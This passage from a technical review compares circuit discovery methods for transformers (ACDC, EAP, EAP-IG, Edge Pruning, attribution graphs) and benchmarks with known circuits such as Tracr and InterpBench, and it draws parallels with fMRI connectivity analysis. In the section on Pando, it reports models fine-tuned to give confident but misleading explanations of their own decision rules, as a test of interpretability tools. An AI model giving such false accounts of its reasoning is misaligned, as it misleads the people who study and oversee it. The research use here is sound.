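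ACDC is also slow. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) ran it on GPT-2 small with 200 examples of indirect object identification. This took more than five hours on an H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. At the same rate per edge, ACDC would take about 26 days on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.9 million edges. The actual time would be much longer, because each run of a model that size takes longer.

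### EAP: estimating every effect from one gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of experiments with a single calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built it on an earlier technique of Neel Nanda's. The gradient of the metric measures how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two activations gives an estimate of what patching would do:

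effect of patching ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

Activations are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

EAP needs one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass through the clean run to compute the gradients. A component's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so a small change has the same effect whichever edge it comes through. All the edges into the same input therefore share one gradient, and scoring each edge takes only a dot product. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top *k*.

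EAP's estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between the two activations, but the metric often curves. Suppose an edge carries a single number, *a*, and the metric is *a*², with *a* = 2 on the clean prompt and *a* = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 4 to 0, a change of −4. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a*, which is 4 at the clean point, so EAP predicts a change of (0 − 2) × 4 = −8, double the real effect.

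Swapping the two prompts makes the error worse. If *a* is 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, the true change is +4, but the gradient at the clean point is 0, so EAP predicts no effect and gives an important edge the lowest possible score. With KL divergence as the metric, every edge gets a score of zero. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so all the gradients there are zero. EAP therefore has to use another metric, such as the logit difference.

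Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with an *R*² of 0.27, and EAP overstated the effects about twofold. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, just as *a*² does. EAP still did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Inaccurate scores can still be useful if they rank the important edges highest.

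### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along a path

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a task on which EAP did not score the important edges highest. GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP underrated the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for this task, and the circuits it found were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges.

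Their fix, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), keeps the EAP formula but replaces the gradient at the clean point with the average of gradients taken at points between the clean and corrupted prompts. In the *a*² example, the gradient falls steadily from 4 at *a* = 2 to 0 at *a* = 0. Its average is 2, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 2 = −4, which matches the true change.

In practice the average covers only a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five, which here would be *a* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points average 2.4, so the estimate is −4.8, which is much closer to the true change of −4 than EAP's estimate of −8. With the prompts swapped, EAP predicted no effect, while averaging over five points gives an estimate of 3.2. The true change is 4.

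In a real transformer, EAP-IG changes every activation together, whereas this example varied one edge and held everything else fixed. The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, perhaps 40 per cent "Mary" and 60 per cent "John", and runs the whole model on the blend, even though the blended token matches no real word. Even with an unlimited number of points, the score may differ from the effect of patching that one edge. A variant that blends component outputs instead is slower, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

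Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On the task of naming the country that a capital city belongs to, the gap was 0.2 or more on a scale where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. Surprisingly, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of individual edges more accurately, but it was better at identifying the 50 or so most important ones. On indirect object identification, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods stalled at about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching scores soon passed 0.8, so the gradient approximation evidently still reduces faithfulness.

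*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how fast the gradient changes. For *a*², the correction adds ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4 to EAP's −8, giving exactly −4.

### Learning a mask over the whole graph

EAP scores each edge as if it were the only one changed, although the final circuit depends on removing thousands of edges together. Mask-learning methods instead choose all the parts of the circuit jointly. They assign each part of the model a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the part's activation, 0 replaces it with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The final circuit contains the parts whose numbers end up above a threshold.

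Subnetwork probing began as a way to study what language models learn about grammar. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) searched a trained model for subnetworks that could perform tasks such as labelling parts of speech. As *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes it, the method has one mask value for each weight and minimises

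loss = error on the task + λ × number of non-zero masks

λ is the penalty for keeping a part. If λ is 0.01, a part is worth keeping only if it cuts the error by more than 0.01. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adapted the method to circuits by applying the masks to components such as heads, measuring error as KL divergence from the full model, and using corrupted activations instead of zeros.

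Gradient descent needs a smooth quantity, but the number of non-zero masks changes in whole-number jumps. The usual solution is to draw each mask value at random from a distribution stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clip the result to between 0 and 1. Masks then have a real chance of being exactly 0 or 1, while the distribution they are drawn from can still change gradually.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, masks edges instead of components. Each component receives the sum, over all earlier components, of

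*z* × current activation + (1 − *z*) × corrupted activation

with a separate *z* for every edge. Because components normally share one residual stream, Edge Pruning has to store every output separately, which takes more GPU memory. The researcher sets a target for the share of edges to remove, and the penalty adjusts during training to meet it.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect object identification, with prompts from 30 templates. Every circuit left out about 96.6 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges:

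| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples (lower is better) | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than chance. Edge Pruning takes hardly any longer with more examples because the number of training steps is fixed. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100s. The circuit it found there had 1,041 edges and evaluated logical expressions with 79 per cent accuracy, against 82 per cent for the full model.

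Because mask learning trains for faithfulness directly, any set of edges that reproduces the model's output scores well, even if the full model doesn't rely on those edges. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves warn that a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the model computes its answer.

### Attribution graphs

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning usually treat whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. A single MLP block contributes to many unrelated behaviours, so finding it in a circuit may reveal little about what it does there. Attribution graphs, which have much smaller nodes, were developed in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). *Circuit Tracing* ext有ends a method from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda).

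The researcher first trains a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the start of an acronym. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features.

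For a given prompt, the features then take the place of the MLP blocks. They are an imperfect copy, so the method adds error terms to make up the difference. The resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The method also freezes the attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws on each token, along with the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. One feature's direct effect on another is now linear:

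edge weight = activation of the source feature × virtual weight from source to target

The virtual weight here includes paths through the frozen attention heads. If the source has an activation of 3 and the virtual weight is 0.5, the edge's weight is their product, 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edge weights, so if that total is 2, this edge supplies three-quarters of it. The calculation doesn't require a corrupted prompt.

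Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the algorithm rescales their absolute weights so that the edges into each node sum to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path to the output. If a feature supplies half of a node's input, and that node supplies 40 per cent of the output's input, the feature's influence through that path is 0.2. Keeping the features that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

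Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which uses a made-up name, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these features lead to the output "DAG".

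Such a graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppressed features in the original model and measured the effect on other features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a separate test, they compared the effects of disturbances in the two models. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over later layers.

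Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain why a head draws on a particular token. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to whatever made the head attend to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

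Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested attribution graphs on completing a war's end date, a task for which researchers had already worked out much of GPT-2 small's circuit. The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, but the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted nearly the same years regardless of the starting year. In the earlier analysis, the years that neurons promoted depended on the starting year. The transcoder may have divided up the computation differently from the model.

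### Costs and current use

| Method | Cost | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | Never reconsiders a removed edge |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Assumes that effects follow a straight line |
| EAP-IG | Up to about five times EAP | Averages a few gradients on blended prompts |
| Subnetwork probing, Edge Pruning | A training run for each task | Trains with partial masks, then rounds them |
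| Attribution graphs | Training a transcoder, then roughly one backward pass per feature traced | Replaces the MLP blocks and freezes attention |

Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can reuse it for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 H100 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 for one with 9 billion.

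The older algorithms are still in use in 2026. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract their 75 circuits from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends EAP-IG as the default among the 13 algorithms in the CircuitKIT library. The library also includes a newer variant, EAP-GP, which follows a curved path adapted to the model instead of EAP-IG's straight line and takes about twice as much compute.

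Most of these algorithms need corrupted prompts, which limits their use. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such prompts are feasible for tasks built from templates, such as indirect object identification, but much harder to write for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. Two algorithms in CircuitKIT work without corrupted prompts. IBCircuit learns a mask from clean prompts alone, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, then follows the relevant part through the model.

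Attribution graphs have spread since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making them. Some recent work tries to avoid transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own MLP neurons describe its computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries related to transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, so the best choice of node is still disputed. Other researchers are automating the slow work of interpreting the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) groups related neurons and describes each group in words, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features.

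### How the algorithms compare with neuroscience methods

Some of these algorithms resemble methods used in neuroscience. ACDC, like the PC algorithm, starts with a dense graph and deletes every connection that is unnecessary according to a test. Mask learning, like regularised inverse covariance, balances accuracy against a penalty that the analyst sets.

Circuit discovery intervenes on the model by patching, whereas the PC algorithm and most other fMRI methods only observe. It also doesn't have to infer the direction of each edge, which was the hardest problem in NetSim, because the computation graph already fixes it. The algorithm only has to determine which edges matter.

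EAP estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. It uses gradients computed from the model's own equations, which give the exact effect of a very small intervention, so it isn't observational in the way that correlation is. Errors arise when EAP extrapolates from that effect to a large intervention. An fMRI analyst doesn't have the brain's equations and has to assume their form when using a DCM.

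Researchers use both attribution graphs and DCMs to infer influences from a substitute for the real system. But interpretability researchers can also suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the graph's prediction holds, which is rarely possible with a person in a scanner.

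## Transformers with a known circuit and what methods recover from them

Suppressing a feature tests one prediction of an attribution graph. Scoring a whole circuit requires a complete reference circuit, which language models do not come with. Some researchers create one by compiling a program into a transformer's weights, so the program determines the circuit. Others train a transformer to implement a circuit they have chosen. Many use a circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand in a real language model, although nobody can be sure that it is right.

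### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose few operations match what a transformer's parts can do. An elementwise operation applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position draws on and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

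Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not. Each position then selects itself and everything before it, and averages the marks. For the input "xacx", this gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr converts the program into a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It then turns each operation into a component, assigns the components to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. In this example, an MLP block works as a lookup table from tokens to marks, and one attention head averages the marks. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention, so the compiled model also has an attention layer before this MLP and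 another MLP after the head, both of which do nothing. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one the mark and one the fraction.

The circuit therefore has these edges:

- from the token embedding to the first MLP
- from the first MLP to the head's value input
- from the position embedding to the head's query and key inputs
- from the head to the output

An algorithm that reports an edge through either idle layer has made a mistake.

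Even when the true circuit is known exactly, an algorithm can miss true edges because their activations are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is "xacx" and the corrupted prompt is "aacx". Patching the MLP changes the first mark from 1 to 0 and the final fraction from 1/2 to 1/4, which reveals the path from the tokens through the MLP to the head. The head also uses edges from the position embedding to work out which tokens to average. Patching those edges changes nothing, because both prompts have the same positions. Replacing their activations with zeros would reveal their role, which resampling from a prompt of the same length cannot do.

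### Recovering compiled circuits

Researchers usually evaluate the recovered edges by edge AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a method scores two true edges at 0.9 and 0.4, and three false edges at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs of a true and a false edge, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Compiled circuits are fairly easy to recover. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) ran ACDC on compiled models and on trained models that follow the same circuits. In all but five cases, ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the trained one.

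A test this easy may not separate good methods from mediocre ones. ACDC and subnetwork probing scored very similarly in an earlier comparison that used circuits found by hand and a few compiled models. Gupta and colleagues also point out that most weights in a compiled model are zero and that no two variables share a dimension, which makes compiled models poorly suited to tuning methods meant for trained networks.

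### Training a transformer to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow known circuits. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small models, each performing one task, such as detecting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled RASP program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from the TracrBench collection. The last model follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

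The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The leftover components are outside the circuit.

The training method is strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). An interchange intervention is activation patching under another name: the model runs on a base input, *b*, while one component keeps the activation it had on a source input, *s*. The training objective has three terms:

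loss = interchange loss + *w* × strictness loss + behaviour loss

The interchange loss makes the circuit's components do their assigned jobs. Training patches a component in the compiled model, patches its counterpart in the new model in the same way, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

interchange loss = error(compiled model on *b* with *V* from *s*, new model on *b* with *V*′ from *s*)

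*V* is the compiled component and *V*′ is its counterpart in the new model. Suppose the task is counting "x" tokens, *b* is "xacx" and *s* is "aaaa". Patching the compiled MLP sets every mark to 0, so the final answer falls from 1/2 to 0. The new model is penalized unless patching its own MLP also lowers its answer to 0.

The strictness loss stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Training patches one of these spare components, *N*, and penalises any departure from *y*, the correct answer for the base input:

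strictness loss = error(*y*, new model on *b* with *N* from *s*)

In the same example, patching a spare head must leave the answer at 1/2.

The behaviour loss requires the new model to give the right answer when nothing is patched:

behaviour loss = error(*y*, new model on *b*)

The strictness loss distinguishes SIIT from an earlier method, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues explain the need for it with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 using three nodes, only one of which is in the circuit. Suppose the circuit node outputs 3*x* + 2, the two spare nodes output *x* and −*x*, and the network adds the three outputs. For *x* = 1 the total is 5, which is correct. If the circuit node's output comes from *x* = 4 instead, the total is 14, as the circuit predicts. Both the behaviour loss and the interchange loss are therefore zero. But if the first spare node's output comes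 from *x* = 4, the total is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 when it should still be 5, an error that only the strictness loss penalises.

For the 16 models in their main comparison, they set *w* between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained each model until it passed every intervention test on held-out inputs, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. For 69 models added later, they patched a random half of the spare components at once. This discourages a spare component from learning to compensate when another is patched.

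### Where the planted circuit is inexact

The planted circuit holds up well under the interventions used in training. In the 16 main models, patching a single spare component almost never changed the answer. The worst case was a component in the "x"-counting model, where patching changed the answer 9 per cent of the time.

Other kinds of ablation give less clear-cut results. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting one spare component to zero changed the answer every time. The strictness loss allows a spare component to add a constant to the output, and zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

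They also replaced all the spare components at once with their averages, a procedure close to the usual test of faithfulness. The 14 models that sort inputs into categories kept between 63 and 100 per cent accuracy. For the "x"-counting model, none of the answers was within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and 84 per cent were within 0.25, a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1. A researcher who judged this planted circuit by faithfulness under average ablation would probably reject it.

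The opposite problem occurs in a model that returns its input. Patching one node in its planted circuit had no measurable effect. An algorithm that omits this node scores lower, even though the omission is consistent with the patching result. These discrepancies are a reason not to give much weight to small differences between high scores.

### Results on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five algorithms on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one with masks on nodes and one with masks on edges. They varied ACDC's threshold and subnetwork probing's penalty to get circuits of different sizes. SIIT controls whole heads but not their query, key and value inputs, so they counted a head as found if an algorithm found any of these inputs.

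The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than one from the other method, with ties counting as half:

| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing, which had come out about equal to ACDC in the earlier comparison. ACDC's lead over the edge version was statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but with only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

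EAP may have done badly because of how SIIT models are trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, slightly changing an activation barely affects the loss, even if replacing that activation completely would change the answer. This affects EAP most, because EAP-IG also uses gradients from points where the model is less certain, and ACDC doesn't use gradients.

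EAP did better in a later rerun. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested the same algorithms on 15 InterpBench models and one new one, for comparison with a neural network they had trained on planted circuits. EAP's median edge AUROC was slightly below their network's median of 0.946. They used other models with known circuits to choose, separately for each method, how to turn scores into circuits, and this may have helped EAP. EAP-IG had the highest median when they compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available score threshold. This fits the original finding that neither EAP-IG nor ACDC was clearly better.

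InterpBench is also less varied than one would expect from a set of 86 models. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of them had the same circuits as 8 others, after merging each head's query, key and value inputs. Many of the tasks apply a function to each number in a list, such as squaring it or taking its sine. One MLP can compute any of these functions by lookup, which probably explains much of the duplication. An average over all 86 models would therefore give a lot of weight to a few simple circuits.

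Planting a circuit does not always work. Tan and colleagues used SIIT on 30 more programs, and 21 of the resulting models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known reference circuit in a real language model is the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand in 2022 and described 26 attention heads, grouped by role.

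In the earlier prompt about John and Mary, duplicate-token heads detect that "Mary" appears twice. Previous-token and induction heads help detect the repetition by another route. S-inhibition heads use the result to steer later heads away from "Mary", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "John", to the output. Negative name movers work against the correct answer, and backup heads can take over from the name movers.

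Developers of new algorithms often check whether their methods find these heads. *CircuitKIT* runs six algorithms on GPT-2 small and compares their top-scoring heads with the published ones, to confirm that its software finds "the right components and not merely a high-scoring subgraph". *IBCircuit* (2026) more cautiously describes its test as reproducing circuits from previous work. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) likewise tests whether its method can recover "known circuits from prior work", with IOI as one of its two tasks.

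An algorithm that finds the published heads agrees with Wang and colleagues, but both could be wrong, because nobody built GPT-2 small to contain this circuit. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on patching, which is also the basis of most discovery algorithms, so the two could agree because they make the same mistakes. And if an algorithm finds a real component that the researchers missed, that component counts as an error.

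Gupta and colleagues patched components of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts. Patching a component in the published circuit changed the model's answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for components outside it. But some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

They excluded the first MLP block from these averages. Patching it changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied it, and the reference circuit that ACDC's developers used for scoring leaves it out. An algorithm therefore scores lower if it reports this block, even though the block is by far the most influential component on this test.

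The roles researchers assign to heads can also be uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in another model, Pythia-160M. Earlier work on the same task had labelled it a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

An experiment by Haklay and colleagues gives some independent support for the published roles. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads, reasoning that heads with the same role should be interchangeable, and scored how well different groupings matched the results on a scale from −1 to 1. The published grouping of IOI heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. This suggests that the groups are real, but not that the list of heads is complete. Leaving out the backup heads would explain why their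 list had only 18 heads.

Well-known circuits pose another problem when the method under test is a language model, because the model may recall the published findings. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each head in a published circuit does. The agent did fairly well, but Claude could also list specific heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without being given any experimental results. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

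When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy eventually fell sharply, so it was using the evidence to some extent and not relying only on memory. At lower noise levels its accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to memory or to a pattern still visible through the noise.

Planted circuits reduce this risk because they are much less well known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components to 84 InterpBench circuits, so researchers can grade an agent's explanations against the original programs. Other benchmarks, such as MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), need no reference circuit because they score how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour.

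### Planting a decision rule

A researcher may care more about predicting what a model will do than about recovering every edge. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted a decision rule in a language model and tested whether interpretability tools helped an agent predict the model's decisions. They knew the rule exactly but did not control which components implemented it, so the test does not measure whether a tool finds the right edges.

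They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each input had ten fields, and the rule depended on one to four of them. One rule gives "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Every model they kept followed its rule with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

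An interpretability tool can look useful even when asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields, and a third to give no explanation.

The agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 used this information to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 other inputs. The circuit-tracing tool produced attribution graphs using ready-made transcoders for Gemma. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the agent predicted correctly:

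| Information given to the agent | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Plus input gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

The column headings refer to how the models were trained. Only the agent in the last row saw the explanations.

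Circuit tracing did not measurably improve accuracy. Accuracy was 1.7 and 2.3 points lower with it in the first two columns and 0.5 points higher in the third, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points on each figure. It also did not help the agent identify which fields the rule used. For models with no explanation training, the agent scored 60 per cent with circuit tracing and 62 per cent without it on a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 78 per cent with relevance patching, which is also based on gradients.

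Gradients helped, but only modestly. A simple program that didn't use the model's internals got 77.1 per cent right in the first column by sampling decision trees that fitted the ten examples and taking a majority vote. This is close to the result for input gradients, although the program had the advantage of being built on the fact that the rule was a decision tree. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try 78 ways of improving the predictions over about 25 hours. The best one beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

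They then examined what several of the tools were measuring. Scores from relevance patching depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule. Scores from the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into token predictions, depended much more on which field it was. They did not include circuit tracing in this analysis, so the reason it failed is less clear.

One possible reason is that the fine-tuning changed only the query and value weights of the attention heads. Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they miss any part of the rule that works by changing which tokens a head attends to. Fine-tuning the MLP blocks instead would test this explanation.

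## Errors from choosing the wrong nodes

Before estimating any connections, a neuroscientist must decide which brain regions to treat as nodes. Most circuit discovery algorithms use a transformer's heads and MLP blocks. A bad choice of nodes can spoil all the later analysis. FMRIB calls the damage from badly drawn regions the "most striking result" of all the complications in NetSim.

### Mixed signals in NetSim

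Two of NetSim's 28 simulations imitate badly drawn regions, using a network of ten regions and 11 connections. In one, each region's BOLD signal contains a fairly small amount of one other region's signal. The pairings are random but the same for all 50 simulated subjects. In the other, the added signals come from a different simulated subject and are unrelated to the network.

*Learning Effective Connectivity Network Structure from fMRI Data* reports how ten existing methods did on these simulations and on a clean version. Joining the scans of all 50 subjects gave 10,000 time points per region.

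| Signals | True connections found, out of 11 | False connections added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10–11 | 0–1 |
| Mixed with another region's signal | 6–11 | 2–11 |
| Mixed with an unrelated signal | 10–11 | 0 |

When regions contained some of each other's signals, every method added false connections, typically about seven. The PC algorithm added only two, but it missed five of the true connections, while the other nine methods found all 11. IMaGES added nine false connections even with its complexity penalty set to six times the default. More data would not have helped, because the same regions were mixed in every subject.

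Mixing the signals had less effect on how accurately the methods identified the directions of the true connections. The ten methods got a total of 77 out of 110 directions right with clean signals and 70 with mixed ones.

### How mixing creates and hides connections

Suppose region A drives region B, with a correlation of 0.5, and region C is connected to neither. Every signal has a variance of 1. The analyst draws C's border too generously and takes in part of A, so the signal recorded for C is

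C′ = 0.8C + 0.6A

This signal also has a variance of 1, and A supplies 36 per cent of it. The correlations become:

| Pair | True link | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| A and C′ | None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B and C′ | None | 0.30 | 0 |

The false link between A and C′ is stronger than the true link between A and B on both measures, so any threshold that keeps the true link also keeps the false one. Partial correlation also makes the true link look weaker, because C′ contains some of A's signal and subtracting C′ from A and B removes part of what they share. If the weight on A were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation between A and B would fall to 0.24.

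Mixing in an unrelated signal does much less harm. If C′ were 0.8C plus 0.6 of a signal from another person's brain, any real correlation between C and another region would shrink by a fifth, but no false correlation would appear. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is easy to tolerate with 10,000 time points.

Mixing can also hide a connection completely. If A raises B's activity and region D lowers it by the same amount, a single node that covers A and D equally has no correlation with B. NetSim hardly tested this case, because almost all of its connections were positive.

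Analysts can easily mix signals from different functional areas when they work with real scans. *Functional connectomics from resting-state fMRI* (Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2013) describes a common approach, which is to group neighbouring voxels (3D pixels) with similar signals and average each group. To compare people, analysts need the same regions in everyone, but the position of functional areas relative to the brain's folds varies from person to person. A map that fits people as a group will therefore cut across functional areas in some of them. FMRIB advises particular caution about regions taken from structural atlases, which divide the brain by anatomy.

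Averaging can distort correlations even when regions don't overlap. *Clustering-Based Inter-Regional Correlation Estimation* (2023) notes that averaging overstates the correlation between regions when the voxels inside each region are only weakly related. Suppose the voxels in two regions correlate at 0.2 with others in their own region and at 0.1 with those in the other region. Averaging cancels out the variation unique to each voxel, so with very many voxels the two averages correlate at 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

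### Heads and neurons with several functions

NetSim's mixed regions did not match the true boundaries between parts of the network. No similar measurement error occurs in a transformer, because an analyst can read each head's output without leakage from neighbouring heads. Heads are real parts of a transformer with exact boundaries, but they may still be the wrong units for explaining a behaviour.

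One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A measurement of one concept then also picks up −0.5 times the strength of any other concept present, but this does little harm if the three rarely occur together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis that an ordinary model uses superposition to approximate a much larger, untangled network.

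OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, which superposition would explain. There is less evidence about whole heads, although the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M clearly does more than its label suggests. One function is also sometimes spread over several heads. Gao and colleagues attribute to this the tangled results that researchers get when they extend attribution graphs to attention patterns.

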